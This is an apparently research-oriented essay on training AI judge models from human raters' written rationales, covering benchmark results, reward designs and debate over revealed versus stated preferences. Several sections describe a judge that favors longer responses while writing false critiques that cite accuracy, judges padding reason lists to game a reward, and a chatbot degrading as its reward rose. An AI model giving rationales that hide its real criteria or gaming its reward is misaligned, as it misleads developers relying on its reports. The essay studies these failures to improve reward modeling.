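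Training by imitation makes both the rater's rationale and the rater's choice more likely, but most of the training is on the rationale. In a 40-word rationale followed by "Response 1 is better", only the "1" states the choice, and the rationale usually makes it predictable. After "Response 2 gets the date wrong", for example, the choice of Response 1 is almost certain. The judge therefore learns which response to prefer mainly by learning which one to criticize.

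If the judge writes the verdict first, the probability becomes

P(v, c | x) = P(v | x) × P(c | x, v)

When a judge is trained to state its verdict before writing its critique, the critique cannot change the verdict, and the judge learns to defend a choice it has already stated. The HelpSteer2 raters also chose first and explained their choice afterwards.

In theory, it makes no difference to the verdicts whether the critique or the verdict comes first. Both formulas describe the same joint probabilities, so a judge that imitated the raters perfectly would pick each response as often as they did, whatever reasons they wrote. But judges learn from a limited number of examples, and their earlier training has already given them meanings for words such as "accurate". If a judge writes the critique first, those meanings can change the verdict. They may not, because a response's length can also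 determine which response the critique calls accurate.

### Adopting the reasons or borrowing the words

The first rater from the reporting model picks the longer response 86% of the time when it is also more accurate and 65% of the time when it is less accurate. For simplicity, we assume the rater always calls the chosen response "more accurate" in the rationale.

A judge that took that phrase literally would check the facts and pick the more accurate response. Its critiques would be true, but when length and accuracy conflict, it would agree with the rater only 35% of the time.

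A judge that relies on length would instead learn to write "more accurate" about the longer response. It would agree with the rater in 65% of the conflicts, and its critiques of those pairs would be false.

An ordinary test would barely distinguish the literal judge from the length-driven judge. If length and accuracy conflict in one pair out of ten, the literal judge matches about 81% of the ratings and the length-driven judge about 84%. The scores are close because the judges pick the same response and write the same rationale in the other nine pairs.

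The literal judge fails to model the ratings, although a developer who cares about accuracy might be pleased with it. The length-driven judge is more worrying for anyone who relies on its critiques, because a developer could read thousands of them without finding any mention of length. The experiment with swapped source labels showed that AI judges can behave this way.

### The HelpSteer2-Preference comparison

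Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of training on rationales, using HelpSteer2-Preference to train several versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge. One version learned to write a rater's full justification, ending in a stock sentence that identified the better response. Another learned to write only the stock sentence, and a third only the label, "1" or "2". The team tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a judge picks the better of two responses.

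| Llama learned to write | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full justification and statement | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 88.1 |
| Statement alone | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Label alone | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 |

All three scored higher than the 84.0 listed on the RewardBench leaderboard for Llama without this training. Learning from justifications therefore helped, but less than learning from bare labels.

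The best Bradley–Terry model that the team trained from scratch scored 92.7, but its 4.6-point lead over the judge that scored 88.1 reflects more than the absence of written reasons. The Bradley–Terry model scores each response separately, while the judges in the table read both and write which is better. Its training also gave more weight to pairs in which raters had a strong preference. Without that weighting, a Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5. So about 1.2 points of the gap correspond to the weighting, 1.5 to the separate scoring, and 1.9 to the change from full justifications to labels. Comparing the three judges in the table is a fairer way to measure the effect of written reasons.

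Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns implicitly why one response is better, and that this works better than basing its choice on human explanations. The result for the version trained on the stock sentence alone doesn't fit that explanation well. Removing the reasons raised the score by only 0.3 points. Replacing the stock sentence with a bare label raised it by another 1.6, although neither contains a reason.

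Most of the label's advantage also comes from one category. Its 6-point lead in Reasoning, which compares correct and incorrect answers in mathematics and code, accounts for 1.5 points of its 1.9-point overall lead. HelpSteer2-Preference left out coding prompts, so a model could learn little about checking a program from its raters' explanations. The full justifications gave the best result on Chat-Hard, which compares good answers with great ones and which the team considers closest to its own data. Whether human reasons helped or hurt may have depended on how closely the test resembled the raters' work.

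Several details of the experiment could also have produced a gap of this size. The training set had only about 6,600 tasks, and raters wrote their justifications in whatever form they liked. Wang and colleagues warn that larger or more structured data could lead to a different conclusion. Training on one justification per task instead of up to three lowered the overall score from 88.1 to 86.1, so the number of justifications per task mattered as much as whether the model was trained on justifications at all. The versions also used different learning rates. If the team chose these by RewardBench score, each figure is the best of several attempts and somewhat inflated.

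Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench when they built HelpSteer3-Preference, partly because some of the benchmark's mathematics tasks lay out correct and incorrect answers differently, so a judge can do well on them by layout alone. RewardBench also mostly tests correctness, which raters readily give as a reason, so a literal judge that could check the facts should have done well on it. And because RewardBench doesn't measure agreement with the HelpSteer2 raters, it can't show whether training on their reasons led a judge away from their ratings.

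The experiment therefore doesn't show that respectable reasons caused the lower score. To test that, a researcher could train another judge on the same pairs, with explanations of the same length that named the measured drivers. If that judge scored higher, the content of the reasons would have caused the lower score, rather than the extra text.

### Rewarding a judge for giving human reasons

More recent work has mostly moved from imitation to reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for reaching the rater's verdict and giving the rater's reasons. Li and colleagues compared several such methods when they tested EnGRICH, which turns human critiques into rubrics. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks for two starting models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B.

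| Training | Comparisons used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Verdict and rationale consistency (MetaJudge) | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Verdict and similarity to human critiques | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| Verdict and rubrics (EnGRICH) | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

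Imitating critiques made Qwen worse and Gemma better, which is consistent with the mixed results from HelpSteer2-Preference. The rewards for matching reasons worked little better than the reward for the verdict alone, except in EnGRICH, the team's own method. But MetaJudge's reward did about as well on Qwen with a fifth of the comparisons, which suggests that a model can learn more from a comparison with a human rationale than from one without.

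The teams that devised the other two rewards report larger benefits. Wang and colleagues found that MetaJudge's reward beat a verdict-only reward by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench. With MetaJudge's reward, the judge also recovered 37% of the human reasons, up from 25%. The other team, also Wang and colleagues, rewards similarity to human critiques. It reports an average of 64.8% for its 7-billion-parameter judge, against 61.6% without that reward. But the seven scores listed for the full method average 63.4%, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong, and the gain may be closer to 2 points than 3.

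Benchmarks made of human preferences are a weak test because a judge can score well by sharing the raters' biases. Code is a better one, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't. The same team had judges pick the best of eight candidate programs for each task in HumanEval+. The model that wrote the programs solved 77.1% of the tasks by itself. This fell to 75.0% when a verdict-only judge chose, and rose to 86.0% when the judge had been rewarded for human-like critiques. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where the two judges reached 66.0% and 67.6% respectively. Learning to repeat respectable-sounding reasons could not alone have made a judge better at finding working code, so at least some of what the HelpSteer3 raters wrote must describe real faults.

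The judge's vocabulary changed too. It wrote "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often than the verdict-only judge, and "comprehensive", "detailed" and "helpful" less often. When the team used each judge to train a chatbot, the chatbot trained with human-like critiques gave shorter responses, and four AI models chose its responses 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the other chatbot's. The shorter responses suggest that the judge favored length less, as one might expect from its less frequent use of "comprehensive" and "detailed". It therefore seems to have learned more than how to sound like a rater.

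EnGRICH has the strongest results in the table, but it is less clear how much human rationales contributed to them. Li and colleagues kept the 60,000 ratings fixed and increased the number of human critiques from none to 12,000. Performance rose at each step, which is good evidence that the critiques added something to the ratings. But some of the gain may have come from Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model that turned the critiques into rubrics and labelled which points a judge had missed.

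The ratings also mattered a lot. In one test, Li and colleagues stopped training the rubric writer after it had learned from the human critiques, so it didn't continue adapting to the ratings. Gemma's average fell from 70.3 to 66.7, slightly below the 67.4 for the verdict-only reward. The drop may have occurred because the HelpSteer3 critiques didn't cover the other kinds of prompt, such as those about safety, or because some of the human reasons were poor guides to the ratings until the later training corrected for this.

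### When the reference rationale is distorted

Suppose a rater chose the longer response because of its length but wrote "more accurate" as the reason. A judge model samples four critiques of the same pair, all of which reach the rater's verdict. Two give length as the reason, and two give accuracy. If the reward is based on similarity to human critiques, each critique earns 1 for the verdict, and the two that give accuracy earn a bonus for matching the rater's rationale.

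GRPO, the reinforcement learning method most of these teams use, makes a critique more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. The two critiques that mentioned length score below the average, so training makes them rarer, even though they were right about the rater and perhaps about the judge. The version of GRPO that Wang and colleagues use also divides by the spread of scores within the group, so the critiques end up at −1 and +1 however small the bonus is. A verdict-only reward would have scored all four the same, neither encouraging nor discouraging the mention of length.

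MetaJudge's multiplied reward is harsher, since it treats the two critiques that named length like wrong verdicts.

These rewards also discourage the literal judge. If the shorter response is more accurate, the literal judge picks it, disagrees with the rater and gets no reward for its critique. The length-driven judge gets the highest reward by picking the longer response and calling it more accurate. Imitation could lead to either judge, but a reward that requires both the rater's verdict and the rater's reason favors the length-driven one wherever the two judges disagree. Developers also have a practical reason to keep this requirement, because the average score dropped to 62.8% when Wang and colleagues tried rewarding good critiques that ended in the wrong verdict.

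MetaJudge's training reward also makes it cheap to guess. It uses average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list. For each reason in the judge's list that matches a human one, the measure takes the share of matches down to that point, adds these shares up and divides by the number of human reasons. If the rater gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is

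(1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

A fourth reason that also matches raises this to 0.60, while one that doesn't match leaves it at 0.42. A judge therefore loses nothing by adding popular reasons to the end of its list. Wang and colleagues limit judges to a fixed number of reasons in testing but not in training. In the work on the similarity reward, researchers found that counting only how many human points a critique covered tended to encourage this gaming, and used a measure that also penalizes superfluous points.

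The harm from this depends on how often raters' reasons are distorted. When a rater correctly writes that a response has the wrong date, the same reward teaches the judge to look for wrong dates. The results on code suggest that correct reasons like this are fairly common in HelpSteer3. They are weaker evidence about requests for stories or advice, where no test can catch a reason that sounds respectable but played no part in the rater's choice.

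*R-Align* uses some references that are justifications by design. For datasets with ratings but no explanations, it gave Gemini-3-Pro the winning response and had it write the reasons for the choice. Gemini could only produce a good argument for the winner, which may not be why people chose it.

Rewarding judges for matching such references improved their reasons more reliably than their verdicts. On PPE-Preference, a benchmark of human votes, the 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with 65.7% of the votes whether or not its training included the references. But including them reduced the share of its correct verdicts with misaligned reasoning from 45.7% to 26.9%. The 8-billion-parameter judge showed the same pattern. These results could mean that the judges kept their old criteria and learned to describe them better, or that their reasoning really improved but their agreement with noisy votes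 couldn't rise any further. The larger judge's score on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, rose from 88.1% to 92.0%, so better descriptions are unlikely to be the full explanation.

The figures for misaligned reasoning also depend on which model wrote the references. Gemini-3-Pro wrote them and graded the judges against them. When it acted as a judge itself, only 1.6% of its correct verdicts on PPE-Preference counted as misaligned. But its verdicts matched the human votes only 62.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for its predecessor, Gemini-2.5-Pro.

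Still, judges' reasons can reveal differences that their verdicts don't. *R-Align* compared two judges that agreed with human ratings about equally often, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3 data, 40% of Qwen's correct verdicts rested on misaligned reasoning, compared with 59% of RRM's. When each judge was used to train a chatbot, the one trained with Qwen kept improving, while the one trained with RRM became much worse even as its reward rose. The judges differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove that bad reasoning caused the decline, but it does suggest that their reasoning differed in more than phrasing.

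### Learning how one person explains

A judge can learn to use raters' wording only if the raters explain their judgments in regular enough ways. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested this with two collections of judgments and explanations, each produced by four annotators. In one, the annotators decided whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other, they scored how similar two questions or sentences were in meaning.

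A single explanation gives only weak evidence of who wrote it. A classifier that used features such as length, negation and words like "may" identified the right annotator 50% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With a representation that removed much of the subject matter, accuracy was about 57% for one explanation and 96% for the average of fifty. The annotators had stable habits, but the topic of each sentence mostly obscured them in a single explanation.

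The team then trained a separate add-on to a small language model for each annotator. The add-on first learned to imitate the annotator's labels and explanations. In a later stage, it learned to prefer that annotator's explanation to one another annotator had written for the same item. For the task with three labels, both explanations in a pair supported the same label, so this stage taught the add-on the annotator's style of explanation but very little about which labels the annotator chose.

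On that task, the further stage made Qwen's explanations easier to recognize. An AI model matched them to the right person 32.8% of the time, up from 30.0%, while Qwen's agreement with the person's labels fell from 63.8% to 62.7%. With Llama, the explanations also became slightly easier to recognize, and agreement didn't change. These differences are small, but they show that a model can come to sound more like a person without judging more like them. The length-driven judge requires this separation between words and criteria.

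Chen and colleagues think the habits reflect more than style. Annotators differed in how they handled uncertainty and in what they counted as missing evidence, and the classifier could still identify them after the team removed everything that simple stylistic features predicted. Part of what the model learns may therefore be an annotator's real approach to the task. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) builds on the same idea by having a model predict each annotator's label and explanation from a learned representation of that person.

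These results come from tasks with four annotators each and no comparisons of chatbot responses, so they don't show how well a judge would learn the habits of HelpSteer3's 6,400 raters. A judge trained on all of those raters would probably pick up what they have in common. If most of them tend to give respectable reasons, the judge will learn that tendency more easily than any one person's quirks, and more data will reinforce it.

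### What people like in a rationale

People's preferences between explanations written by models can also become training data. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, looked for the properties that predict which of two step-by-step answers people prefer. They used 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on model responses, and 80 questions from a smaller benchmark, MT-Bench. Three AI models scored the answers on twelve properties, and the researchers scored a sample themselves. The team then trained a model to predict people's preferences from the scores and measured how much each property contributed.

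Correctness was among the five most influential properties in all eight combinations of dataset and scorer, completeness in seven, and plausibility in five. The researchers defined plausibility as whether a rationale "sounds right", regardless of truth, so people seem to reward that impression as well as correctness. The two are hard to separate, because a scorer who misses an error will probably call the answer both correct and plausible. When the researchers scored the MT-Bench answers themselves, plausibility dropped out of the top five.

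Faithfulness, meaning whether a rationale reflects what the model computed or the evidence it had, made the top five in only one of the eight combinations. This is understandable, since readers who can check a calculation still can't see what produced the answer. Li and colleagues studied only mathematical and logical questions, where errors are relatively easy to find. A reader judging a critique of two bedtime stories has even less to go on besides how convincing it sounds. If developers train judges on people's preferences between critiques, a judge that favors longer stories but writes persuasively about accuracy could do better than one whose critique gives length as the reason.

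## Whether a model should learn the stated reason or the driver

The length-driven judge matches raters' choices slightly more often than the judge that checks the facts, though most people would call it the worse judge. Whether rationales distort a judge's training depends on what the developer wants it to learn. Suppose a rater chooses an answer for its length but calls it "accurate". The rationale is the error if the judge is meant to learn what drives ratings, but if it is meant to learn accuracy, the error is the rater's preference for length. If the rater had no settled preference, neither the rating nor the rationale records one.

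### The case for following ratings

Economists speak of "revealed preferences", which an observer infers from what people choose and not from what they say. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticize the influence of this idea on AI. They explain that preference learning usually assumes that people choose an option c with a probability that grows with its value to them:

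P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

U(c) is the expected value of option c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random. When the options are two responses, U is the reward and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The formula allows only for random mistakes. If raters steadily favor flattering responses, training raises the reward for flattery as if they wanted it. A defender of revealed preferences would say that raters do want flattery, and that they write "accurate" to hide this. Raters can claim to value accuracy without giving anything up, and a developer who overrides people's choices to serve their stated values may be imposing the developer's own values.

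Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, offer some support for this. They cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, and they tested several versions of GPT-5.4-mini. A version instructed to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time when users repeatedly challenged its answers on a benchmark, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Yet participants found the more accurate version less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy.

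However, the accuracy figures come from the benchmark, not from the participants' conversations. In one of the two user studies, 200 people discussed questions with no agreed correct answer, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. They could have wanted the truth and still disliked an assistant that argued with their opinions.

Choices alone also can't establish what a rater values. If β and U both change sign, their product stays the same, so the formula fits equally well if the rater is trying to pick the worse response. Nobody believes that about raters, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how people make mistakes. Tan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem. Ratings can show that length has a large weight, but not whether raters value length or mistake it for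 accuracy.

### The case for following stated reasons

The opposite view is that "accurate" names a standard the rater endorses, and that a rating swayed by length or flattery fails to meet it. One way to test this is to ask whether the rater would stand by the rating after learning what influenced it. Someone who learns that they scored a response highly because it praised their business plan might well want to change the score.

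Tan and colleagues argue more broadly for taking standards seriously. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not the most basic thing for a model to learn. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. We expect a pharmacist, for example, to give the right dose even to a customer who would be happier with a different one.

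But a one-word reason describes a standard poorly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A developer can't learn from the word "accurate" how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer, while ratings at least contain information about such trade-offs. A rater may also repeat a respectable reason from the guidelines without endorsing it.

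### Ratings without a settled preference

Choosing between ratings and reasons assumes that the rater had a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine ratings. They draw on survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

PRISM reports 44 cases in which a participant rated the same model's identical response to the same prompt on different occasions and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. It sorts these cases into four categories.

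| Category | What they think happened | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but answered anyway | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a preference from whatever stood out at the time | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater was confused or inattentive | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
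| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater had a real view that wasn't yet firm | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

If the person who scored the greeting had also written rationales, they might have called it "friendly" once and "too generic" another time. The person may not have had a preference, in which case neither rationale would misreport one. Some people in the choice blindness experiment who justified a response they had rejected may also have had no preference. A judge trained on such rationales would learn criteria that none of the raters hold.

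The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the team selected them for inconsistency. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and that judgment may be too strict for the greeting. PRISM participants scored each response alongside others, so the same reply might reasonably get 100 next to a broken response and 50 next to a livelier one.

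Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four checks on a rater's consistency: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses, and comparing answers to different items about the same value. These checks can reveal an unstable preference, but not a consistent misunderstanding of "helpful". A rater who is always swayed by flattery could also pass all four. Stability is some evidence that a rating reflects something real, but it doesn't show that the rater endorses what influenced the rating.

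### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset of harm ratings to test the effect of inconsistency. The dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They deliberately included many borderline prompts. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request in different words. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

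For the whole dataset, they measured inconsistency with a ratio:

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within one harm theme / expected variance for the same number of that rater's prompts chosen at random

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme, such as privacy, as across unrelated prompts. Raters below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than raters above it. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

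The paper's appendix describes a simulation with a smaller effect. The simulation repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, which may be the source of the headline figure. If so, that figure combines the effects of two opposite filters.

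The ratio may also penalize careful raters. A rater who gives a low score to a question about how schools record grades and a high score to a request for pupils' personal details will have a large variance within privacy, while one who gives 80 to anything that mentions privacy will have almost none. Since PluriHarms contains prompts at many levels of harm, some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been better at distinguishing those levels.

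Li and colleagues treat disagreement in these ratings as information about people's values. They found that traits such as education and experience of online toxicity predicted harm scores, although these and other traits together explained only about 2% of the variation. Filtering could therefore remove random answers or raters with a more permissive view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

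### Four mismatches

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with their sister and asks who was right. One response takes the user's side, and the other points out what the user did wrong. The user, who is also the rater, prefers the supportive response and writes "more accurate" as the reason.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. Participants rated its responses 9% higher when it took their side than when it criticized them. They also felt more strongly that they were right and were less willing to make amends. But they used words such as "objective" and "fair" about equally often for both versions. The comparison probably overstates the appeal of flattery, because the researchers instructed the critical version to treat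 users' actions as unjustified, and some participants may have disliked being blamed unfairly.

Still, someone who praises advice for being objective presumably wants objective advice. In the quarrel case, the developer should adopt the stated standard, accuracy, and have someone check the responses against it. Training the judge to imitate the rationale would teach it to call flattery accurate.

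When the driver is warmth, the rating may be a better guide than the written reason. Suppose a user asks how to tell their children about a cancer diagnosis, and two responses give the same advice. The rater chooses the warmer one but writes "clearer", because warmth seems an unprofessional reason. Warmth is valuable here, and the rater would probably defend it if they felt free to. A judge that learned only to value clarity would not reward it.

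Cheng and colleagues separated warmth from flattery in an experiment with hypothetical conflicts. GPT-4o rewrote its responses in the tone of a close friend without changing the verdict. The friendlier tone changed how participants saw the AI but not how they judged the conflict. So a model can be rewarded for warmth without being rewarded for telling users they are right.

A rating can also deserve more trust than its explanation when the rater is an expert. An experienced programmer may pick the program that copes better with unusual inputs but only be able to write "cleaner" as the reason. The developer should keep the rating and give the rationale little weight, because the rating is evidence of which program works better, whatever the programmer likes. The strength of that evidence depends on the programmer's record, since experts can judge badly, as some of Hammond's clinicians did.

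Suppose a user writes in African American English and asks for a reply in the same dialect. One response follows the request and the other uses standard English. The rater picks the standard English response and cites "better grammar", but chose it because they dislike the dialect. African American English has its own regular grammar, so the stated reason reflects the same prejudice as the rating. A second rater asked to check the grammar could easily make the same mistake. The developer should reject both the rating and the reason, although "better grammar" might be fair if the user had asked for a formal letter in standard English.

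A developer who always followed ratings would handle the warm response and the expert well but would reward flattery and prejudice. Always following stated reasons would help with the quarrel, but it would discard the warmth, learn little from the expert and keep the prejudice. Removing unstable ratings wouldn't resolve any of the four cases, since each rater could make the same choice every time.

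### What a developer wants from raters

The right response to a mismatch also depends on why the developer asked people for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence, and exercising authority. Coyne discusses ratings, but the distinction also matters for rationales.

When raters stand in for the designers, they try to rate each response as the designers would. OpenAI used raters this way for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, and said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. A rationale then helps the designers check whether the rater applied their rules. Any driver outside the rules is an error, even if the rater would defend it. A preference for warmth, for example, would be a bias if the designers wanted a neutral tone, but not if they wanted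 a warm one. The check fails if raters cite the rules but base their ratings on something else.

When raters provide evidence about facts, the developer should treat them like witnesses. A rationale that identifies a wrong date is valuable because someone can check it. A vague rationale doesn't discredit a rater with a good record, but a rater known to favour long answers is a less reliable judge of accuracy.

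Raters can also provide evidence of what a community thinks, such as which jokes it finds offensive. In that case, the driver may be what the developer wants to learn. If people dislike a joke because of its target but say that it "wasn't funny", the rating reflects their reaction and the rationale reflects what they feel able to say. Both are facts about the community, and a mismatch between them could itself be worth studying.

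Coyne argues that a representative group of raters could have some right to settle questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether a model should take a position on a political controversy. Their decision would count because of who they are, whether or not it was correct. A developer who discarded votes because they were poorly explained would be taking that authority back. Juries, after all, usually give a verdict without explaining it. But Coyne doesn't claim that the raters' discretion must be unlimited, and a developer could reasonably refuse to let them discriminate against speakers of a dialect.

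Coyne argues that raters can't both represent the public independently and imitate the designers. The same conflict would arise if a developer claimed to follow the public's preferences but removed raters whose reasons departed from the company's guidelines. The designers would still decide how the model behaves, but the public would appear to share the responsibility.

Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and choosing who decides each one. Designers could set the style, knowledgeable raters could judge facts, a representative sample could report what people find offensive, and a group with authority could vote on political questions. This would help with the warm response, because the rater could score warmth and clarity separately instead of presenting one as the other. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how to weigh the qualities against each other. For example,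 someone would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a warmer answer.

### Before calling a mismatch a bias

The rater who wrote "more accurate" about the longer answer on bread actually preferred it for its length. Whether that is a bias depends on what the developer wanted from the rating. If it was meant as evidence about accuracy, length misled the rater. If the developer wanted to know how long an answer people like, the preference for length is the finding and the rationale is misleading. If the developer had told raters to prefer short answers, the choice broke the instructions, even if the rater enjoyed the longer answer more.

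The developer also has to decide what counts as a real preference. It could be the rater's first reaction, a choice they would repeat next week, or one they would still defend after learning that the response's length had influenced it. A rater might repeat a choice next week but no longer defend it after learning about the effect of length.

A developer also has to judge whether the standard raters name is acceptable as they apply it. Accuracy is a good standard for an answer about bread, but "better grammar" was a bad one for the reply in dialect. A developer who makes these decisions only after seeing the ratings could describe any unwelcome preference as a bias and any convenient one as what people want.

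## How the distortion can be detected

A developer can't decide whether a preference for length is a bias until someone finds that length affected the ratings and that raters seldom mentioned it. Under the reporting model, rationales alone can't reveal this, so a test has to compare them with other evidence, such as the ratings, a feature that an experimenter added, or the guesses of people who didn't make the choice.

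### Comparing mentions with measured weights

The easiest check requires no new experiment. A developer estimates each feature's weight from many ratings, as in policy capturing, and counts how often raters mention that feature in their rationales. The developer then looks for features with large weights and few mentions. This only works for features that somebody thought to measure.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a method that finds features without being given a list of them. It turns each response in a pair into an embedding, a long series of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, here about 4 out of 32 for each pair. One feature might be active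 when only one response has headings.

In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the responses differ. Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The team keeps the feature only if this model's answers correlate significantly with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed.

The third step estimates how each remaining feature relates to people's choices:

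P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

Here β is the feature's weight when the difference in length stays the same. The team also converts β into a change in the chance of winning. The table lists the largest of these changes, in percentage points, and shows only one feature where several tie.

| Dataset | Strongest feature in favor | Strongest feature against | Features that predicted choices |
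|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) | 7 of 22 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) | 29 of 31 |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Uncertain or evasive answer (−14) | 15 of 24 |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) | 13 of 23 |
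| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief reply without substance (−12) | 12 of 25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Long, reflective essay (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) | 7 of 16 |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Short, minimal response (−34) | 15 of 19 |

On LMArena (Chatbot Arena), the response pairs behind the refusal feature often contained a correct refusal and a toxic answer, and users overwhelmingly voted for the toxic answer. Few people would give toxicity as their reason, so a list of features drawn from written rationales would probably not have included this preference.

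In constitutional AI, a model judges responses by a set of written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from judgments to principles. For each pair of responses, a language model proposes rules that would explain the person's choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining rule to the dataset, and the method keeps those that agree with people's choices more often than they disagree. In a first test on artificial data with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the recovered principles were often close to the real ones.

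In a search for biases in about 13,000 human choices, one principle tested was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched 57.1% of the choices it applied to in Chatbot Arena, 57.7% in PRISM and 52.2% in AlpacaEval. A rater is unlikely to give excessive length as a reason for liking a response. A rule favoring numbered lists matched 73.4% of the choices it applied to in AlpacaEval, although it applied to only 12% of the pairs.

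Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's ten strongest features per dataset. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of WIMHF's significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed LMArena users' preference for headings and lists. This may be because its language model is told which response won before it proposes a reason, so it starts from explanations that sound plausible, as raters may do. The later check can discard a plausible reason that doesn't predict choices, but it can't add a cause the model never proposed.

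### How a measured weight can mislead

Both teams warn that their features may not have caused the choices. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was often irrelevant to the request. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got advice on renting clothes to protect the environment. A rater who rejected that response could still truthfully say they care about the environment.

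WIMHF can't estimate how much weight raters give to accuracy. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The comparison therefore lacks one of its most important items, since correctness is among the reasons raters give most often. If accurate responses also tend to have more headings, some of the effect of accuracy will look like an effect of headings.

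The formula also holds length constant, which makes sense for finding other features but prevents it from detecting the effect of length. A developer who suspects that length influenced raters' choices without appearing in their rationales has to measure that effect separately.

Findeis and colleagues point out that different sets of principles may fit the same choices equally well. If "prefers detail" and "prefers long responses" predict the same choices, a rater who wrote "more detailed" may have been responding to detail, or may have been responding to length and given a more respectable reason. Finding that a principle has a large weight but raters rarely mention it is therefore a good reason to run an experiment, but it doesn't show that their explanations were wrong.

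### Whether raters name the features

Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF never used these explanations. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 pairs and asked a language model whether each explanation mentioned any of the four features active for that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the team substituted four random features that were inactive for the pair.

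This is evidence that the explanations contain real information. For example, one rater wrote that a list format made a cycling route easier to follow, and the active feature was the use of a list. Since many explanations were short or vague, 60.4% may understate how often raters noticed the differences that WIMHF found.

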